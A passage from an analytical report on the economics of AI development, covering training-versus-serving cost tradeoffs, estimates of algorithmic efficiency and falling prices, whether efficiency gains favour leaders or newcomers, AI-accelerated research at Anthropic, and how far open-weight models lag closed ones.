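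Reinforcement learning mainly improved the chess models' accuracy on the first attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models gained almost nothing from it, and more pre-training often helped more. A developer that plans to sample many answers per question may therefore want a different mix of pre-training and reinforcement learning from one that plans to sample only one. Shen and colleagues found a similar link between pre-training and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at the size of a leading model.

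### What a newcomer should choose

Suppose Epoch AI's one-to-one exchange holds, and a developer can choose between two equally good models. Model A costs $5 million to train and 5 cents a session to serve. Model B costs $50 million to train and half a cent a session to serve.

| Sessions over the model's life | Average cost with model A | Average cost with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 cents | 50.5 cents |
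| 10 billion | 5.05 cents | 1 cent |

The small developer should choose A and the large one B. Having the choice helps both of them. If B were the only option, the small developer's sessions would cost five times as much, so being able to pay later makes entry easier. But the large developer's average cost is still a tenth of the small developer's.

That gap is wider than in the earlier comparison, where F and c were fixed and a developer at dollar parity paid at most twice as much per session as any larger rival using the same model. Here the newcomer is at parity, with 5 cents for training and 5 cents for serving, but pays ten times as much as its rival, which has enough users to justify training a model that is cheaper to run. Under a one-to-one exchange, c = K/F, with K constant, and the average cost F/Q + K/F is lowest when F = √(KQ). The best training bill is therefore proportional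 to the square root of the number of sessions, and the average cost is inversely proportional to it. With a hundred times as many sessions, the best training bill is ten times as large and the average cost falls to a tenth.

Developers can trade extra training compute for lower serving compute only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that the useful range is often a few orders of magnitude across all methods, but shrinking the model alone covers much less. With the corrected constants, halving a Chinchilla-style model takes 26% more training compute, and quartering it would take several times that increase. Once the leaders have made the reductions that need little extra compute, having more users no longer helps them lower c in this way.

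Uncertain demand gives a newcomer another reason to start with model A, which costs less to train. If it trains model B and attracts only 100 million sessions, it has spent $45 million more on training and saved $4.5 million on serving. If it trains model A and demand turns out to be high, it pays more per session for a while than it would with model B, but it can train model B once it knows the users are there. Models last only months, so it will soon have to train a new one anyway.

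Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has followed roughly this path. It built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and so avoided paying for pre-training. It then began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute in total.

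## How fast is the cost of matching an existing model falling?

Training or using a model with a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, but training one that matches the best on the market gets more expensive because developers keep spending more to improve the best model. People call all three "the cost of AI", so they can easily apply the wrong trend to a newcomer's plans.

The price of using a model and the cost of training one fall for partly different reasons. The price can drop because a provider accepts a smaller profit, or because a developer has trained a small model for longer to make it cheap to run, but neither makes it cheaper to train an equivalent model.

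### Estimating efficiency from scaling laws

Better chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and better methods reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Researchers call the gain from methods algorithmic efficiency, although their estimates usually include better training data as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain at about 1.3-fold a year from hardware and about threefold from methods. Together they cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability by roughly three quarters each year.

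The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They gathered data on hundreds of language models and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are fitted growth rates. A model trained in year t behaves like a base-year model with e^(gt) times as many parameters and e^(ht) times as much text. Since training takes 6ND operations, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. The fit implied that this compute halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold each year.

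The weak point is that budgets and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them made the models better. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gives a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Parker Whitfill thinks the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and Ho accepts that this critique may be devastating.

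Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, on which GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's score, F is the number of operations used to train it and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wants the same score a year later can therefore cut its compute by a factor of

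e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated fall in cost depends heavily on k. It is fourfold using only Meta's Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only its Llama 3.1 models, and the full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall.

A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and draw a line through their training compute over time. With few models, the resulting estimate can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls fivefold in a month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

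Ho's best guess is that methods, including post-training, become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He also gives a good reason to doubt this estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

### Testing the methods themselves

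In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements to measure how much compute each one saved, rather than inferring progress from released models. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute.

The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives a predicted 21.7 times less, so the improvements partly overlap. To reach a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute, the transformer needed 29 times less than the LSTM.

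The advantage therefore grows with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to transformers, 3.7-fold from replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's, and 2.6-fold from the other improvements they counted. Together, these multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. For a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period may have been just 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

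This makes the historical rate a poor guide to the future rate. Someone matching a 2026 model already starts with a transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule, and can't gain from adopting them again. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

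This is a long extrapolation, though. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 runs used thousands of times as much compute. The experiments also didn't test reinforcement learning or better training data, which may be where much of the progress came from.

### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2 is a good test case because its methods and much of its data are public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with GPT-2's 2019 recipe on OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens that closely resembles what OpenAI used. They trained others with a recipe and text collection from 2025, and compared the two groups on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

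The 2025 combination of data and model design matched the 2019 combination with about one-fifteenth of the compute, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Better data alone gave a 12-fold gain, and better model design alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was only about a third of the product of the separate gains.

Patel and Han's largest runs took 10¹⁹ operations, which cost about $19 at the $1.87 per 10¹⁸ operations used earlier. With the 2025 recipe and data, matching the 2019 run's scores would cost about $1.25. If hardware improved 1.3-fold a year, the 2019 run would have cost about $90 on the chips of its day. The cost of matching it would then have fallen about 72-fold in six years, or roughly twofold a year. If the cost had fallen fourfold a year, it would have dropped from $90 to about 2 cents.

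These runs probably understate progress at larger sizes. Some improvements help only big models, and others made it possible to train them. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. On the other hand, they suspect that careful filtering of data matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messier text.

A comparison with GPT-3 gives a somewhat higher rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

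| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to models of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling-law fit | about 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores and training compute | 6-fold |
| Ho's best guess | All of training, including post-training | 10-fold |

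The experiments give lower rates than the statistical studies, partly because the experiments cover fewer kinds of progress. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, also inflates some estimates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. That was possible only because someone had already trained BERT, and estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the original model.

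### What happens to a $500 million model

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a final training run. The table shows what it would cost someone else to match the model later, at three rates of cost decline.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, as in the GPT-2 comparison | $250 million | $125 million | $63 million |
| 4-fold | $125 million | $31 million | $8 million |
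| 13-fold, from Ho's best guess and better hardware | $38 million | $3 million | $0.2 million |

A fourfold decline seems a reasonable central assumption, but after three years the highest cost in the table is more than 250 times the lowest. The $0.2 million figure is hard to believe for a developer starting from scratch, though it might be possible with a lot of distillation.

Even the fourfold rate assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper, but lately it hasn't. H100 rental prices rose by 40% in 2026, and the newer B200 costs so much more to rent that it saves customers little. If computing costs stayed level and methods improved threefold a year, matching the $500 million model would cost $167 million after one year and $19 million after three.

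All of these sums cover only the final run, not the experiments behind it.

### The price of using a fixed capability

Prices are easier to track than training costs because providers publish them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025, mostly from archived web pages, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. A model with a low price per token can therefore still count as expensive if it uses many tokens.

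They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in price for models that score equally well. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, because a customer who cared only about those two things would have no reason to buy the others.

The equation doesn't show why prices fell, so the researchers removed two of the likely causes, increased competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the first, they reran the analysis on open-weight models alone. Any company with suitable chips can serve an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to cost, and any further drop should mostly reflect better technology. They then divided the result by their estimate of how much cheaper hardware had become, and attributed what remained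 to algorithmic efficiency.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | too few models | too few models |

The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Algorithmic efficiency in serving models accounts for a factor of about three, which matches the threefold estimate for training only by coincidence.

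The hardware adjustment is debatable. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43 because they assumed that hardware costs fell by 30% a year. That figure seems to come from an estimate that performance per dollar rose by 30%, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and leave about 3.5-fold for algorithms. Arithmetic per dollar is also the wrong measure for generating answers, which depends more on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Some of the improvement attributed to algorithms may therefore have come from chips.

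The role of competition is even less certain. On the mathematics benchmark, prices fell two and a half times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones, which could mean that closed developers cut their profit margins. On the science questions, the two rates hardly differed. The margins of error are also wide, and the one for software problems includes a price rise. When the science results included every open-weight model, not just the best value at each date, the yearly fall was only 1.2-fold, less than the gain from hardware alone.

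### Thirteenfold a year, or 40%?

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a faster decline. Since 2023, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a model that OpenAI released in January 2025, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

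That is more than 80-fold a year, far above the average. Prices fall fastest for capabilities that have just become available. The cost of a given score drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until its competitors catch up. A newcomer that takes a year to match a leading model would arrive after the steepest part of the fall, and the price it could charge might have fallen further than its training bill.

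*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much smaller decline of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a range of 10% to 59%. Zhu tracks listed prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for capability. Roodman tracks only the cheapest way to reach each score, so a single very cheap model can lower his figure sharply even if most listed prices don't change.

Customers tend to move to cheap models, which makes Roodman's figure more relevant. Zhu studied 56 models with public data on their use in 2025 and found that prices adjusted for capability fell about 7-fold a year when models were weighted equally, and about 21-fold a year when they were weighted by token use.

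Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, rather than from developers cutting the price of existing models. When Zhu followed the same models over time, their prices fell by only 7% a year. The decline therefore happened in steps, with half of it in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. By Zhu's main estimate, prices adjusted for capability didn't fall from January to July 2026.

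### Can these price falls be trusted?

Developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work, and benchmark questions can end up in the training data. Either would make the price of capability seem to fall faster than it does. To check for this, Zhu looked for benchmarks that worked differently for models released in different years, and found signs of such differences in six of the nine benchmarks the test could cover. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models but did change the distances between them. With one common statistical correction, the estimated yearly price fall shrank from 53% to 30%. With Zhu's main method, the change was within the margin of error.

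The same problem affects estimates of training efficiency that rely on benchmark scores. Ho thinks it should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models carry over some of their gains to other tasks.

Another objection is that list prices aren't costs. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price could be a subsidy. That was a fair worry when margins were thin. But Anthropic's gross margin rose from about 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% a year later. Its serving cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell almost sixfold, so for Anthropic at least, costs fell faster than prices. The losses that remain at the big developers come largely from research, not from serving. (Most large customers also negotiate discounts, and nobody outside the companies knows whether these have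 grown.)

Newer models may also use more tokens for the same job, which the price per token doesn't reflect. Roodman's study and *The Price of Progress* both avoid this problem by measuring the cost of answering the questions. Zhu tried to do the same for the market as a whole but couldn't tell whether the cost of a completed task had risen or fallen. Zhu had only one set of token counts, measured in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months too. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

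For longer pieces of work, the model is only part of the cost. A person also has to set up the task, deal with failed attempts and check the result, and the cost of their time isn't falling 13-fold every year. The price trends for exam questions and chess puzzles therefore probably overstate how fast longer work is getting cheaper.

### The frontier gets more expensive

Developers have used their efficiency gains to build better models. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year as the year before, the cost of training these models has grown about 3.2-fold a year.

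Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4 gives almost the same growth rate. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula, which would have cost roughly $2 million on the hardware of the time. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost around $940 million. Compute therefore grew about 4.4-fold a year, and cost grew about 3.4-fold. Because methods also improve threefold a year, a 4.1-fold annual increase in compute has the effect of a 12-fold increase.

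The cost of a single training run has grown less steadily of late. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that models improved over about a year without much growth in training compute. But total spending on computing is still rising quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing, including both research and serving customers, was increasing fourfold a year. OpenAI's research compute grew only 1.6-fold in 2025, but it will grow about threefold in 2026 if half of the budget still goes to research.

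Customers who always want the newest model haven't seen prices fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that when they didn't hold the score constant, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose over time, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified.

If a frontier model costs $500 million today and the cost of matching it falls fourfold a year, a match will cost $31 million in two years. Over the same period, the cost of a new frontier model will rise to $4.5 billion if it triples each year, or to about $1.3 billion if it grows only 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's research compute did in 2025. Even the lower figure is 41 times the cost of the match. The matching model would be two years out of date by then, while the best open-weight models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year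 or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

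## Do efficiency gains help latecomers or leaders more?

A better training method lets a newcomer match an existing model for less money, but the leaders can use the same method to build a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the access effect, which is the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, from the performance effect, which is the rise in the performance a given budget can achieve.

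They write performance p as a function of i, the money a developer invests in training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and rises as chips improve, while f_a converts operations into performance and rises as methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This drop in cost is the access effect. Anyone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could presumably train a better classifier than in 2017, and that improvement is the performance effect.

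Suppose a newcomer has $50 million for training and a leader has $5 billion. A new method makes training ten times as efficient, and both adopt it. The newcomer can now train a model that used to cost $500 million, and the leader can train one that would have cost $50 billion. The leader still has 100 times as much to spend.

The newcomer's new model also falls well short of the leader's old one, which cost $5 billion. The newcomer needs another tenfold efficiency gain to match it. If the cost of matching a model falls fourfold a year, two tenfold gains take about 3.3 years, so the newcomer stays that far behind as long as both budgets hold steady. This is a long lag in a market where Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models only months old.

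Pilz and colleagues conclude that new capabilities spread to more developers over time, but the biggest spenders always get them first and have little competition until others have them too. They expect smaller companies to specialise. Their examples from 2023 include models for finance, coding and role-play that beat GPT-4 in their niches but did much worse in general.

### When does an equal ratio mean an equal advantage?

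Customers pay for what a model can do, and a hundredfold difference in compute can mean a large or a small difference in that.

On Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability score, the leader in the example is ahead by about 0.77, somewhat more than the 0.56 gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The lead is the same after the tenfold gain, so an equal ratio means an equal advantage on this measure.

The answer is different when models are compared by error rate. Under the Chinchilla law, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's error rate on a task should fall roughly in proportion to this part of the loss once errors are rare. A leader with a hundred times the newcomer's compute would then make about half as many mistakes, however good both become.

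They also link a model's error rate to the length of the tasks it can complete. If a task has n steps and the model fails at each with probability ε, the model completes it with probability (1 − ε)^n. That probability is 50% when n is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete with 50% probability.

| | Newcomer | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step, early on | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
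| Errors per step, later | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
| Steps completed half the time, early on | 69 | 138 | 69 |
| Steps completed half the time, later | 693 | 1,386 | 693 |

The gap in error rates shrinks to a tenth while the gap in task length grows tenfold, although both describe the same two models. Someone who gives a model short jobs and checks each one would soon stop paying extra for the leader's. Someone who wants it to work unattended for a week would not. (Progress on this scale is slow. By the same exponent, a tenfold fall in errors takes nearly three million times as much effective compute, or almost eleven years at fourfold a year.)

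In some uses, performance reaches a level beyond which improvement adds little or nothing. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and Pilz and colleagues point out that a voice-controlled device with a fixed set of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Smaller developers catch up in such uses because the leader has little useful improvement left to make. In trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, a slightly better model may take most of the reward.

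### Why the gap might close anyway

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers eventually catch up even if the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. The "meek" developer keeps its training budget at $1,000, while the leader starts with the same amount but increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, and both train on the same kind of text.

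The authors assume that a model trained with C operations has this loss:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula. If both start with C₀ operations, the gap in loss after t years is

gap = 1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8)^t × C₀]^(−0.155) − 1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t × C₀]^(−0.155)

At the paper's 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, C₀ is 10²⁰, which gives these values:

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
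|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The leader pulls ahead quickly at first, but each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, while chips and methods keep improving for the meek developer. The gap peaks after 3.3 years. This timing depends only on the growth rates and the scaling-law exponent, so a larger starting budget would not change it. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

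The assumption about spending is extreme, since it leads to a $110 trillion training run in the table's last row, and nobody will spend that much. If the leader's budget stops growing sooner, the meek developer has less to catch up with.

But the ratio between the two models' losses above the floor keeps growing. The leader's is about half the meek model's at the peak, a seventh after ten years and a fiftieth after twenty. If error rates are proportional to this loss, the leader's model can manage tasks fifty times as long after twenty years. So the convergence matters commercially only if customers care about the difference in loss, and they have no obvious reason to.

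Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three authors of the original paper, have since made the condition precise. They define a measure P as meek if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

as t grows, for any growth rates b > a > 1. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, including any benchmark scored from 0 to 100%. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given some mild conditions on its shape. That rules out most of them, because log log C barely grows at all: going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations raises it by about 2%.

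Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. They assume that a developer with a fixed budget progresses at 55% of the leader's speed from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and they use METR's earlier estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months. After five years, their formulas give the leader a horizon of about 37 hours and the other developer one of 2.6 hours. On tasks that take a person four minutes, the leader's model would succeed 99.6% of the time and the other developer's 96%.

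Evidence from actual models is thin. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap narrowed sharply. But this comparison concerns the price of using a model, and a leader may well have trained the cheap model itself. When they grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed level or grew, and they call the data inconclusive.

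The paper also describes two ways its argument could fail. First, it assumes that both developers train on the same fixed body of human text, so both run out of things to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a language model learns, and they may give the leader an unending supply of new skills to learn. Second, a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Only a small share of text involves arithmetic, for instance, but a language model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict it. A task can therefore become possible quite suddenly, and only for developers with enough compute.

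The argument also fails for customers who pay only for the best model. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The leader wins even when its advantage has become too small to notice.

### Methods that favour the biggest developers

So far, every developer has gained equally from each improvement, but that may not be true of methods that work better at larger scale. Suppose a new method makes a newcomer's $50 million run ten times as efficient and a leader's $5 billion run thirty times as efficient. The newcomer can then do what used to take $500 million, and the leader can do what would have taken $150 billion. The ratio of the leader's effective spending to the newcomer's rises from 100 to 300.

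The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that such methods have mattered a great deal. The paper estimates that leaders gained 168 times as much from better methods between 2012 and 2023 as someone limited to runs of 10¹⁶ operations. But a serious newcomer can train at a much larger scale, since $50 million buys more than 10²⁵ operations at the prices used earlier. The experiments don't show whether better methods still help larger runs more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations.

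Secrecy can have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, when something leaks, or when another team has the same idea. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which they probably get earlier and more cheaply than their cloud customers do.

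The longer a leader's methods stay secret, the greater its advantage. If methods become three times as efficient each year and each improvement reaches the newcomer a year late, the leader's methods are always three times as efficient as the newcomer's. The effective ratio in the example then stays at 300 instead of 100. Improvements that never spread put the newcomer further behind, because their effects accumulate. If half of the leader's yearly progress in methods, measured on a logarithmic scale, stayed secret permanently, the fixed-budget developer in Fogelson and colleagues' model would progress at about 34% of the leader's speed instead of 55%. If it benefited only from better hardware, that figure would be 13%.

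Fogelson and colleagues point out that neither secrecy nor scale changes which measures converge in the long run. A small developer still approaches a benchmark's ceiling as long as it makes some progress, but it takes longer, and a company that has to pay its staff can't wait that long.

### Does AI speed up its owner's research?

Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that leaders might one day use their own models to find better methods, and so increase their advantage. That has begun to happen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its AI systems.

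The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR accepts no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), although they give it access and free tokens.

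METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

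The doubling is far from certain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

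Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make METR's conclusions hard to check, but the stated reason implies that Anthropic believes it has methods or results that rivals lack and could use.

AI models help everyone who can pay for them, so the speed-up widens the gap between leaders and latecomers only if leaders gain more from it. They might, partly because they have better models in-house, while a newcomer that rents the public version of Claude works with an older one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included more of Anthropic's recent internal models.

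Compute for experiments may matter more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. This is because researchers still have to test their ideas, and improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

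Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. He uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute. When Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, since its spending on compute for uses other than serving grew about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. In the model, a fivefold increase in research compute is enough to double the pace, although Anthropic's earlier pace also relied on growing budgets.

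Tadepalli's explanation is less favourable to a newcomer than METR's, because a newcomer can mostly buy AI assistance but can't get a hundredfold research budget that way. By Greenblatt's formula, a newcomer with as many researchers and the same AI models as the leader, but a hundredth of the research compute, would improve its methods only an eighth as fast. To keep up, it would need about 43 times the leader's research labour. It could still copy methods the leader has published or failed to keep secret, which costs much less than discovering them.

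METR studied a single company, so its assessment doesn't show whether smaller developers have sped up too. A similar study of a developer that uses only public models would help answer this question.

### What would tell the two views apart?

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Pilz and colleagues accept that a performance ceiling lets smaller developers catch up, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a small advantage can decide a contest. They differ on which case is typical. Most benchmarks can't settle that, because scores capped at 100% converge whichever view is right.

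A better test would be how much extra customers will pay for the leader's model. The test would compare two developers that train their models independently, one with 100 times the other's budget, before and after a tenfold gain in efficiency. If customers will then pay a smaller premium for the leader's model on the work they need done, the Meek Models argument holds commercially. If the premium lasts, the performance effect is keeping the leader ahead. The developers must train independently because a small developer that distils the leader's model benefits from the leader's spending.

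Nobody has run this comparison. Anthropic's heavy reliance on recent models is weak evidence that efficiency gains help leaders more, because customers who upgrade at the same price haven't shown that they would pay more. Stronger evidence would be customers who keep paying several times the price of a year-old equivalent for long, unsupervised work, even after cheaper models have become good at it.

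## How close have developers with smaller budgets come to the leaders?

On most measurements, the best of the smaller developers are three to eight months behind the leaders. By comparison, if the cost of matching a model falls fourfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget should be more than three years behind.

These measurements mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only the developer and its partners can run. This only roughly matches a comparison of small budgets with large ones, because OpenAI, Google and very large Chinese companies such as Alibaba also publish some open-weight models. But several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers that had far less to spend than OpenAI.

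### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when closed models reached the same score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier measurement, from October 2025, was three months, or 7 points.

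The lag of any single model is much less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Those scores put K2.6 between five and eight months behind, but its error range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could have been weaker than GPT-5 or stronger than any closed model then on sale.

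The US government measures the lag through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models at the Department of Commerce. It uses a method from school testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

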